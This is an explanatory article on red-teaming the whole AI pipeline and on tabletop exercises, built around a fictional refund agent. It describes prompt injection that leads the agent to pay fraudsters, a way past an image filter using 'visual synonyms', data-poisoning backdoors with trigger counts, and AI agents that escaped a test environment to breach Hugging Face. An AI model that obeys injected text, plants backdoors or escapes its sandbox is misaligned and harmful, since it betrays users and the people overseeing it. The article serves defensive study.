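# Red-teaming the whole AI development pipeline, and tabletop exercises for AI failures

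## What red teams, AI pipelines and tabletop exercises are

Red-teaming means assigning a group of people, the red team, to find out how a system or plan could fail, either by attacking it or by challenging the assumptions behind it. The blue team defends the system, detects attacks and responds to them. Armies, intelligence agencies and computer-security departments have used red-teaming for decades, and since about 2022 AI companies have made it a standard check on new models.

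A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people say what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds. A facilitator describes the situation, and the players say whom they would call and what they would switch off. The facilitator then gives them an inject, a new piece of information that may upset their plan. Nobody touches a working system. Tabletop exercises and red teaming both descend from the military war game.

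### The stages of an AI pipeline

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The AI pipeline is the steps that produce a model and put it into use, along with the software and people involved.

1. Data collection: developers gather text, images, code or recordings, discard some of it and label some of the rest.
2. Training: a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until the model's predictions fit the data.
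3. Fine-tuning: developers train the model further on chosen examples or graded answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.
4. Integration: engineers connect the model to the rest of the product, such as databases, filters and the screen that the user sees.
5. Testing: the developer, and sometimes outsiders, check what the model and the product do.
6. Release: the company opens the system to users, all at once or in steps.
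7. Operation: people use the system while staff watch for faults, answer complaints and install updates.
8. Retirement: the operator switches the system off, moves its users elsewhere and decides which data to keep.

Real projects often repeat or skip some of these stages. Complaints about a system in operation can become training data for the next version, and many organisations start at integration, with a model that another company trained. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts its seven-stage framework earlier, with the decision whether a problem needs AI at all, because some failures begin before anyone writes code.

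### From the war game to the security test

In 1811 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian official in Breslau, devised a war game on a sand table. His son, an army lieutenant, moved it onto a large-scale map and published the new rules in 1824. According to Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, the son's version was the first to mark the opposing sides in red and blue. Blue stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. Players wrote out their orders and gave them to an umpire, who worked out what happened and told each side only what a real commander would know at that moment. The chief of the general staff declared that this was training for war and no game at all, and a royal decree directed every regiment to play it regularly. (Majumdar and colleagues date the army's adoption to 1812. That is too early, since the game that went to the regiments was the son's.)

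The Prussians used war games, which they called Kriegsspiel, to train officers and try out plans. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff from 1891 to 1906, played his follow-up problems mostly from the Red side, that of Germany's opponents. From 1897 he rehearsed an invasion of France through Belgium, and the games routinely ended with the French army surrounded. Vego writes that Schlieffen did not consider the political and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country in any of these games, though some historians hold that he saw those consequences and misjudged how Britain would react. A game can test a plan thoroughly on the points its designer included and still leave the plan's worst assumption untested.

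Many officers found the early war games tedious because of their loss tables and long calculations. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the written rules and letting an experienced umpire decide each outcome. The resulting "free" war game was quicker and more popular. Modern tabletop exercises also rely on someone who knows the field to judge what would plausibly happen next.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute with US Air Force funding, developed two Cold War versions of the war game in the mid-1950s, because its mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what a game could show. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces the history of both games using RAND's archives. The mathematicians wanted a scientific instrument that could predict the results of a strategy. They reduced 19 countries to quantities such as crop yields and military forces,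 and fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb in advance. Depending on the circumstances, an attack destroyed 30 to 60 per cent of the target's capital and killed 15 to 40 per cent of its population. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bomb attacks, and the third player, a fictional Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries.

RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built a rival game, which they ran four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Area experts played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could make any move that the referees did not reject as unreasonable. They submitted their moves in secret to the referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. Herbert Goldhamer, one of the designers, added a "Committee on Nature" to introduce events that no government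 controls, such as a famine, a leader's death or an unexpected invention. These events worked much like injects in a tabletop exercise today. In the fourth run, 13 people, including three senior State Department diplomats, worked almost full time for a month.

No run of this second game ended in nuclear war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. That is plausible, and players' recollections support it, but the comparison cannot establish it because the two games also differed in their players, their rules and how much each side could see. RAND also no longer had a device that could play the recordings of the mathematicians' game. It is safer to infer that a game's design affects what its players do, which makes the outcome of any one game a poor forecast. *Some Observations on Political Gaming*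 (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists education, the discovery of new research questions and the chance to test a strategy before real events did among the benefits of such games. Colleagues took the format to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and by 1958 the State Department was considering it for training diplomats.

Playing the enemy well in a wargame means looking for weaknesses in one's own side, and some organisations came to want that scrutiny without the rest of the wargame. By 2003 the US Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates as well as people who play the adversary. The summary of red-teaming in the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) hardly mentions an enemy and centres on analysing and challenging an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions.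 The ministry's publications still connect red-teaming with wargaming, as the *Wargaming Handbook* from its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre is a companion volume to an earlier guide to red-teaming.

Computer security took the attacker's role from this tradition. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to act as intruders against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found. Over the next two decades such teams also began using physical break-ins and deceiving staff. These methods distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a defined target. A security red team also tests whether a guard will let a stranger in and whether anyone will notice the intrusion.

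In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort the red-teaming methods that had accumulated by then into three families. Alternative analysis builds the best case against the prevailing view, simulation acts out hypothetical conditions, as in war games, and vulnerability probing collects evidence of how a system breaks under attack or in rare conditions. Under this older, broader meaning, a tabletop exercise is almost a kind of red-teaming, but it is useful to distinguish the two in AI work because they examine different things.

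### How the term narrowed

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 to look for security holes, and later widened its task to include failures such as offensive or false output. Several other developers adopted the method in 2022. In February, Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would expose bad behaviour in another. In April, OpenAI reported that outside experts had probed its image generator, DALL·E 2. In August, Anthropic described a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and judged for themselves what counted as harmful. The narrowing therefore began slightly before the public had heard of this work, since ChatGPT did not appear until November. The method drew publicity in August 2023, when participants in a public event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, looked for 21 kinds of flaw in models from eight developers.

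These projects all use prompting, in which a person or a program types requests into a finished model and looks for bad outputs. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and found that prompting was the dominant technique. But President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, a definition that covers much more than the system's answers.

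Red teams had good reasons to test generative models by prompting them. A generative model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and its developers do not fully know what the training data contain, so nobody can predict its behaviour by reading the design. Prompting also finds flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers got past DALL·E's block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before it deployed the system.

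Critics object that prompting starts too late and examines too little. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming was meant to question a project from its conception, whereas AI companies mostly test what they have already built. A security practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues saw his job as a red-teamer as pointing out that a company should assess its risks, not as breaking models. These two publications are not independent, since both have authors from the same nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Not all AI red-teaming is this narrow. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving outside testers access to early models without safeguards as well as to products with safeguards in place. Some security professionals would instead narrow the term, denying that testing for unfairness or bias is red-teaming at all.

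### Testing the model and testing the system

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the AI model, which is the trained algorithm, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. Similarly, model-level red-teaming probes a trained model through its inputs and outputs, while system-level red-teaming tests the whole pipeline and the product built on the model, including software, procedures and people.

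Testing a model on its own can miss failures in the product built around it. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website that tells customers how to take their medicine. Testers send the model 10,000 questions, each with a made-up prescription attached, and it never gets a dose wrong, so the chain releases the product. But the website looks up prescriptions by telephone number, and one customer shares a number with her father. When she asks about her tablets, the software sends the model her father's record. The model reads the record correctly and tells her to take his dose of a blood thinner.

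The model would still pass the same 10,000 tests, because its answer was correct for the record it received. The fault is in a database lookup that the people testing the model had no reason to run. A system-level red team would have asked how the product identifies the speaker, and then signed in as two members of one household.

Model-level testing is still useful, since a model that got doses wrong would endanger customers however good the database was. Findings at each level can also suggest tests at the other. Once the pharmacy knows that its software can supply the wrong record, model testers can check whether the assistant notices when the name on the prescription differs from the name of the person asking.

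### Failures in the system and failures in the response

Suppose the pharmacy first hears of the mistake when a hospital nurse calls on a Saturday evening. The call-centre worker has no instructions for this. The engineer on duty can take down the whole website but not the assistant alone, and does not know who can authorize either step. Nobody has decided who would warn other customers. Even a skilled attack on the software would not have revealed these gaps.

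A tabletop exercise could have revealed it in an afternoon. The facilitator reads out the nurse's call to the people who would have to act on it and asks what they would do first. Some of them belong to the blue team, but a shutdown on a Saturday also involves managers, lawyers and whoever speaks to the press. If the company has a playbook, a plan for who does what in a given kind of incident, the exercise tests whether people can follow it. The aim is to find failures in the response, rather than in the system as in red-teaming.

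War gamers often design games for the same purpose. Hanfling's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* describes a simulation of a nuclear reactor meltdown in Taiwan, with teams for Taiwan, China, Japan and the United States. The designers wanted to learn how civilian and military sub-teams would communicate in a crisis, so the game did not need to focus on the reactor's engineering.

Red teaming and tabletop exercises each supply something the other lacks. People who invent a crisis scenario tend to choose one they have already prepared for, and players can dismiss a scenario they find far-fetched. A red team's finding is harder to dismiss because the facilitator can tell players, for example, that a lookup returned the wrong patient's record last month, and start the exercise from there.

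Tabletop exercises, in turn, give red teams untested beliefs to check, because players describe the system as they think it works. The pharmacy's engineer might say that the logs would show which customers had received a wrong record, and the conversation would move on. The red team can test this by causing the fault on a test copy of the website and then trying to find it in the logs.

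## Deciding what to test, who tests it and with what access

Before a red team starts testing, someone has to decide which failures matter most, who should look for them and what those people may see. Suppose an online shop plans to let an AI agent (a program that can take actions as well as write text) answer complaints and pay refunds. The agent runs on a supplier's language model, which the shop has fine-tuned on records of past complaints. The shop and the figures about it are fictional.

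### From a drawing to a threat model

Planners start by drawing a diagram of the system. For the refund agent, it shows the customer's message, the order database, the model, the software packages that connect them, the payment tool, the employee who approves large refunds, and the logs. Microsoft warns in its threat modelling guidance against relying on the simplified picture in the design documents. The planners have to find out how people really use the system, which outside data it takes in, and where a human must approve an action.

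The drawing also needs a boundary, which depends on the failure being studied. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a telephone. If nobody hears the bell at the far end of the house, the analyst can stop close to the telephone, but if the problem is static, the analyst has to look much further along the line. Similarly, a shop worried about rude replies can end its drawing at the model, while one worried about stolen money has to include the payment company.

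Next, the planners list what needs protecting. Money and customer records are obvious. Microsoft adds users' safety, their trust in the answers and the integrity of the instructions that reach the model, and says that teams often under-protect such abstract assets. The list should also include things the system must never do, whatever the benefit. The shop might decide, for example, that the agent must never send money to an account that did not pay for the goods. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) likewise starts from assets, and follows them through the infrastructure for both developing and running AI agents.

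The planners then mark each point where data or control passes from one party to another. For example, a customer's message enters the model's input, a supplier's package enters the shop's software, and the model's output becomes a payment. The first of these points is specific to AI. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as a single stream of text, so a sentence in a customer's complaint can work as a command, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft says many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, but it gives no figures.

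The fourth step is to list who or what could cause harm. For the refund agent the list might read:

- Outsiders: a fraudster writes messages meant to trick the agent.
- Data contributors: customers file false complaints that end up in the tuning data.
- Suppliers: a package maker ships an update that an attacker has altered.
- Insiders: an employee raises the refund limit for a friend.
- Ordinary users: a tired supervisor approves whatever the agent proposes.
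- The model itself: after training that rewarded closing complaints quickly, the agent pays claims it should question.

Planners easily leave out threats that come from the model itself. The blog Shostack + Friends separates threats to a machine-learning system, such as model theft, from threats that come from it, because people who discuss "AI threats" often mean different ones. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared a model that acts against its developers' intentions to a disloyal insider, but judged that such models seemed to pose very little risk at the time. That judgement is now out of date. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

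Finally, the planners write the threat model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out examples under six headings: the AI system, what it has permission to do, the people involved, the weakness, the consequences and a possible defence. One example is an office assistant that can read and send email and follows hidden instructions to send company data to an attacker. Another, which involves no attacker, is a chatbot that gives false legal advice to someone who then relies on it in court.

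A threat model for the refund agent could be short: "A fraudster hides instructions in a complaint. The agent follows them and pays him up to £200, which it can do without approval. He repeats this until someone checks the monthly accounts. A lower limit would reduce the loss." From this, the testers know what to try and what would count as a failure.

The threat model also determines what equipment and information the testers need. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, and if it fears a smooth talker, it gives them personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may find nothing and leave the bank falsely reassured. Testing software can mislead in the same way. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and found that each one's design assumes a particular threat model. Garak, from the chip company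 NVIDIA, concentrates on prompt injection, so a clean result from it is no evidence about altered packages. More than half of the tools that run tests used an AI model to score the answers, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were.

### Seven stages, and too many questions

A threat model covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Majumdar and colleagues ask different questions at each of seven stages of a system's life, which can help writers think of more. The table condenses their questions and applies them to the shop.

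| Stage | What the red team asks | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does the problem need AI, and what must the system never do? | Would it be enough to refund every claim under £10 automatically? |
| Design | How could the parts interact unexpectedly, and how might people game the system or rely on it too much? | Will supervisors read a claim before approving it? |
| Data | Whom do the data leave out, and who could have tampered with them? | Do fraudulent complaints go into the tuning data? |
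| Development | Could a compromised library or tool get into the software? | Who checks a package update before the shop installs it? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, can the system keep partly working or go back to the old version? | Can the shop stop refunds and keep the chat running? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice a slow decline, or would false alarms hide it? | Does anyone track the share of claims that the agent pays? |
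| Retirement | Which data survive in backups, and what still depends on the old system? | Do the agent's payment permissions end when the agent does? |

Majumdar and colleagues propose the framework but describe no project in which a team worked through its seven stages, and they offer no evidence that doing so finds more problems than ordinary testing. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI systems, whose behaviour is probabilistic. The questions are still useful as a checklist, since asking them takes little effort.

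Answering all of them would take a great deal of work, and a small team that tries to cover everything will do each part badly. Another objection is that if red-teaming can mean questioning a business plan, inspecting a software library or reading a backup policy, a company that says it has red-teamed its product has told its customers almost nothing. The term was vague even when it mostly meant prompting. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry cases and research, had to ask what definition each exercise used, what counted as success and which risks the testers had in mind.

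Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, answer the charge that a wide definition spreads effort thin. Computer security has long faced more possible attacks than anyone can test, so its red teams write down the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers and test what those attackers would probably do. On this view, a team uses this threat model to choose what to test from everything the wide definition allows. Narrowing the definition would do more to fix the priorities in advance, always in favour of the model, than to save effort. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team widened its task partly because products gained access to outside tools.

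The reply seems right about effort, although it relies on the example of computer security, not on a measured comparison of AI red teams with and without threat models. It only partly answers the complaint about meaning, because the statement "we red-teamed it" is uninformative unless the company also publishes the threat model and says which stages it did not test.

Strict priorities can also leave out dangers that nobody has imagined. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to do some red-teaming with no predefined categories. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. An analyst might consider only the dangerous biology a model learned in training, and miss that a user can now paste that knowledge in. After a finding like this, the planners revise the threat model.

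### Fault trees and event trees

Once the shop has written down several threats, it needs to compare them. Nuclear and aerospace engineers do this with fault trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to produce the outcome, and an OR gate joins faults that can each produce it alone. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because a vague one makes the analysis unmanageable and a very specific one leaves out most of the system.

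For the shop, the top event could be that attackers get at least one large fraudulent refund within a year. Three routes lead to it. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | It begins | It gets through | It ends in a payment | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tuning data | Someone plants false complaints: 0.02 | Data checks miss them: 0.5 | The tuned agent pays such claims: 0.8 | 0.008 |
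| Compromised package | An attacker alters a package the shop uses: 0.05 | The shop installs it: 0.4 | Its code reaches the payment tool: 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Hidden instructions | A customer sends some: 0.9 | The agent obeys at least once: 0.1 | The agent's permissions let it pay without approval: 0.5 | 0.045 |

Each row is an AND gate, so its three probabilities multiply, as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The rows meet at an OR gate, so only one route has to succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.992 × 0.990 × 0.955, or about 0.938, which leaves a combined risk of about 6.2%.

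The hidden instructions make up most of the risk. Suppose the shop lowers the limit above which an employee must approve a refund, and this halves the last factor in that row, from 0.5 to 0.25. The row falls to 0.0225 and the combined risk to about 4.0%. If the shop instead keeps the current limit and makes its data and package checks perfect, which removes the other two routes, the risk is still about 4.5%. On these figures, one change to the agent's permissions reduces the risk more than perfecting the checks at two other stages, so the red team should spend its first days trying to get round the approval rule.

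Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend looking for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults enough to cause the top event. Each row of the refund table is a minimal cut set. A route that needed only one fault would deserve attention even if its number were low.

An event tree runs forwards from one event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. If the event is that the agent has obeyed a hidden instruction, the tree might first branch on whether an employee has to approve the payment. If not, it branches again on whether an alarm sounds after the third refund to the same account. One path ends with a blocked payment, another with three lost refunds and another with several hundred. The fault tree cannot distinguish between the last two, because its top event has already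 happened in both.

The hard part of this calculation is estimating the inputs. Nobody at the shop knows whether the agent's chance of obeying a hidden instruction in a year is really 0.1. If it is 0.01, the combined risk is about 2.2% and the packages become the largest part of it. If it is 0.3, the combined risk is about 15%. The tree is therefore most useful as a list of numbers worth finding out, and a red team can help estimate this one by sending the agent a few thousand hostile messages.

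Even then, the shop could mistake a low success rate for safety. If one hostile message in 1,000 succeeds and fraudsters send 1,000 in a year, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, and the true figure may be higher because attackers learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues make this point about fraudulent emails, where the failure of the first 100 attempts shapes the next one. Attack routes can also depend on each other. An employee who can slip false complaints into the tuning data may also be able to raise the refund limit.

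When analysts can't get a number from a test, they ask experts, who tend to overrate whatever was in the news. The Delphi method is meant to limit this bias by having the experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers.

A tree can also be wrong because of what it omits. Vesely and colleagues imagine a system with events that each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Its designers add a backup, multiply the two probabilities, and get one in a million. An event outside the analysis, with a one in 10,000 chance, is now a hundred times likelier than the combined failure they calculated. An absurdly small result means that the system will fail in some way nobody considered. The refund tree, for instance, has no row for a customer who tells the agent a convincing lie.

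Managers may also dislike the result of a risk analysis. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Sinha and colleagues would rank weaknesses by weighing the risk against the likelihood of an attack. Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood, because a fault that appears once in a million interactions may appear thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. It would instead use severity to decide which faults get attention and likelihood to choose the kind of response, such as human review for rare disasters and automatic controls for frequent faults. Estimating likelihood per year instead of per interaction would resolve part of this disagreement.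 Microsoft's rule is safer when the harm would be irreversible and the likelihood is a guess.

### Choosing the team

Developers should decide which threats to test for before they choose the testers. In OpenAI's external red-teaming, as Ahmad and colleagues describe it, the company starts from its open questions about a model and the threats it wants testers to consider, then picks people to suit. Each area of testing should have a starting hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL·E 3, they shifted to misinformation and biased images, which call for different experts.

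OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will see, and gives them instructions, an interface and a format for their reports. The interface affects what they find, because testers who use the ordinary product behave more like customers, while those with access through code can run tests in bulk. The testers record each prompt and response, the kind of harm and how serious they think it is. Afterwards the company compares these records with its policies, and turns some of the examples into automated tests to repeat on later models.

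Internal testers know the system, can start early and can see material that the company will not show outsiders. OpenAI uses them to choose the first areas to test. External testers bring knowledge that the company lacks, and they have less reason to be lenient. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. Outside testing also costs more, exposes people to disturbing material and lets some researchers see a product before their rivals do. All of this is OpenAI's account of its own practice, which does not compare what insiders and outsiders found on the same model.

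Technical skill alone will not cover the shop's list of threats. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do, but these complementary gaps suggest using teams with both kinds of specialist. Some specialists disagree, arguing that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that forcing it into the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through an AI component or ordinary software.

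They also advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists where the threat is to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists where it is a chemical or biological weapon. The refund agent needs more ordinary expertise. A security tester can examine the packages and the payment tool, and someone who has investigated refund fraud will know which lies tend to get refunds. A complaints clerk can describe what supervisors actually do on busy days, such as the Monday after a sale.

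Before the work starts, the team and its host should agree on rules of engagement. These set the scope, the prohibited actions, the legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and who may publish what and when. The shop's rules might allow hostile messages to a test copy of the agent but forbid any that could affect a real customer's money.

### Choosing the access

Testers who see only a model's outputs have black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its internal activity as it runs. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when testers see the probability the model gave to each word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code, logs and company documents. This last category often matters most for a system-level red team.

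| Access | What testers can check in the refund agent | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the hostile messages they try lead to a payment | Which untried messages would work |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model processes hostile and honest messages differently | Where the behaviour came from |
| Training data | Whether someone planted false complaints | Whether the false complaints changed the agent's behaviour |
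| Source code and logs | Which packages run, and what the payment tool permits | Whether supervisors read the claims they approve |
| Staff and documents | How approval works on a busy day | Faults that nobody at the shop knows of |

For each guess in its fault tree, the shop can ask what a tester would need to see to replace it. Seeing the agent's outputs is enough to improve the 0.1 guess for obeying hidden instructions, but sending the agent messages won't show whether the shop's staff would install an altered package.

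Black-box results also depend heavily on the tester's skill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so results vary with the tester's techniques.

Deeper access does not always help, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model. In the first task, auditors estimated how differently a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, treats two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger auditor mattered more than internal access. In the second, auditors tried to catch a developer who replaces the model's real response with its response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. In the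 third, they tried to spot lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer, a stage of calculation between input and output, was crucial, but access to further layers was not.

These results are useful in negotiating with a supplier who refuses access to a model's internals, since extra queries can sometimes make up for the refusal. They are weak evidence about a whole product, because two of the three tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment and none varied access to source code, logs or staff. Access to training data can also help. In an exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to outputs did not.

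The version of the system matters as much as the depth of access. Ahmad and colleagues explain that an early model without safeguards shows its baseline capabilities, but it is awkward to use and its faults may be gone before release. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards. Only the released product is complete, including the monitoring that suspends abusive accounts, but by then users are already exposed to any remaining faults. The shop could have its testers attack the tuned model first, then the complete agent, with its approval rule and alarms, before any customer uses it.

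Outsiders seldom get to choose what access they have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, and no one sees everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or basic documentation of training. A few evaluators embedded in companies now see much more.

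According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again.

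## Testing the data

In the refund agent's fault tree, the shop's data checks had a 0.5 chance of missing planted complaints, but nobody had measured that figure. A data red team can measure it by testing what the checks let through. The team also traces where the training data came from and finds out whether the shop could undo the damage.

### How bad material gets in

Most of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, comes from web pages. Many developers take the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and run them through filters that extract the text, remove duplicates and reject apparent junk. Anyone who can publish a page, or comment on somebody else's, can therefore add text that a future model may train on. Code comes from open repositories, where anyone can upload a project. For fine-tuning, contractors write sample answers,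 customers rate the answers they get, and other AI models generate more examples.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that does this openly, giving website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to feed to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. Other attackers may have a narrower target, such as the email filter in a tabletop scenario from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

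Training data can have faults even when nobody has tampered with it. Majumdar and colleagues warn that training sets often leave out unusual cases and certain groups of people. If the shop trains its agent only on complaints typed into the website, the agent learns nothing from customers who prefer to telephone. Filters can also create gaps. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran real technical documentation through a copy of the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used public training set, only 0.3% of it passed (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026).

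Private records get into training data by accident. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Truffle Security, a firm that sells tools for finding leaked keys, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. The firm found 221,303 passwords and access keys that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Someone had pasted one of the keys into a chatbot along with some code. The key ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations and was then copied about 18 times, so deleting the original would not have removed the copies.

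Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model then scores well because it has seen the answers. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a simple check. A program removes punctuation and capitals from the training examples and test questions, then looks for exact matches and for heavily overlapping runs of eight words. If exact matches reach 10%, or near-duplicates reach 20%, the developer has to revise the data before going on. Rates half as high produce only a warning. A reworded question could pass this check, since it might share no run of eight words with the original.

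### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning a web-scale dataset was practical. Some image datasets were lists of web addresses, some of which had expired, so anyone who bought the expired addresses could choose what later users downloaded from them. Zhang and colleagues recount that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets for about $60. Researchers at the time usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share of a larger dataset.

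In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only after a particular trigger. In this case, the model wrote gibberish after a certain phrase. Gibberish is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

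The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of its training data. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to mean visibly broken text.

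The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This was the one dangerous behaviour in the study, and it was tested only with poison in the fine-tuning data. The study did not show that 250 web documents could plant such a behaviour during pretraining, or that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that follows. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

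Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of three models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived every later stage of training. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the more effective of two triggers and on 10.5% with the weaker one. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, the rate for the weaker trigger was 1.4%. That result comes from a single training run, and the stronger trigger was not tested at that level, so it may understate the danger. It still suggests that 250 is a poor estimate of the number needed for harmful behaviour. The poisoned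 models scored within a point of clean ones on ordinary capability tests after pretraining, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a milder effect, a preference for one company over its rival. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining. Training the model to follow instructions cut the increase to under 3 points. Larger models kept less of the preference, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The most likely reason is that a vague preference and a fixed response to a trigger are different things to learn. Neither result is strong evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

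Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because an attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It adds that the difficulty of getting any poisoned documents into a training set has always limited attackers more than the number of documents has.

### What the filters let through

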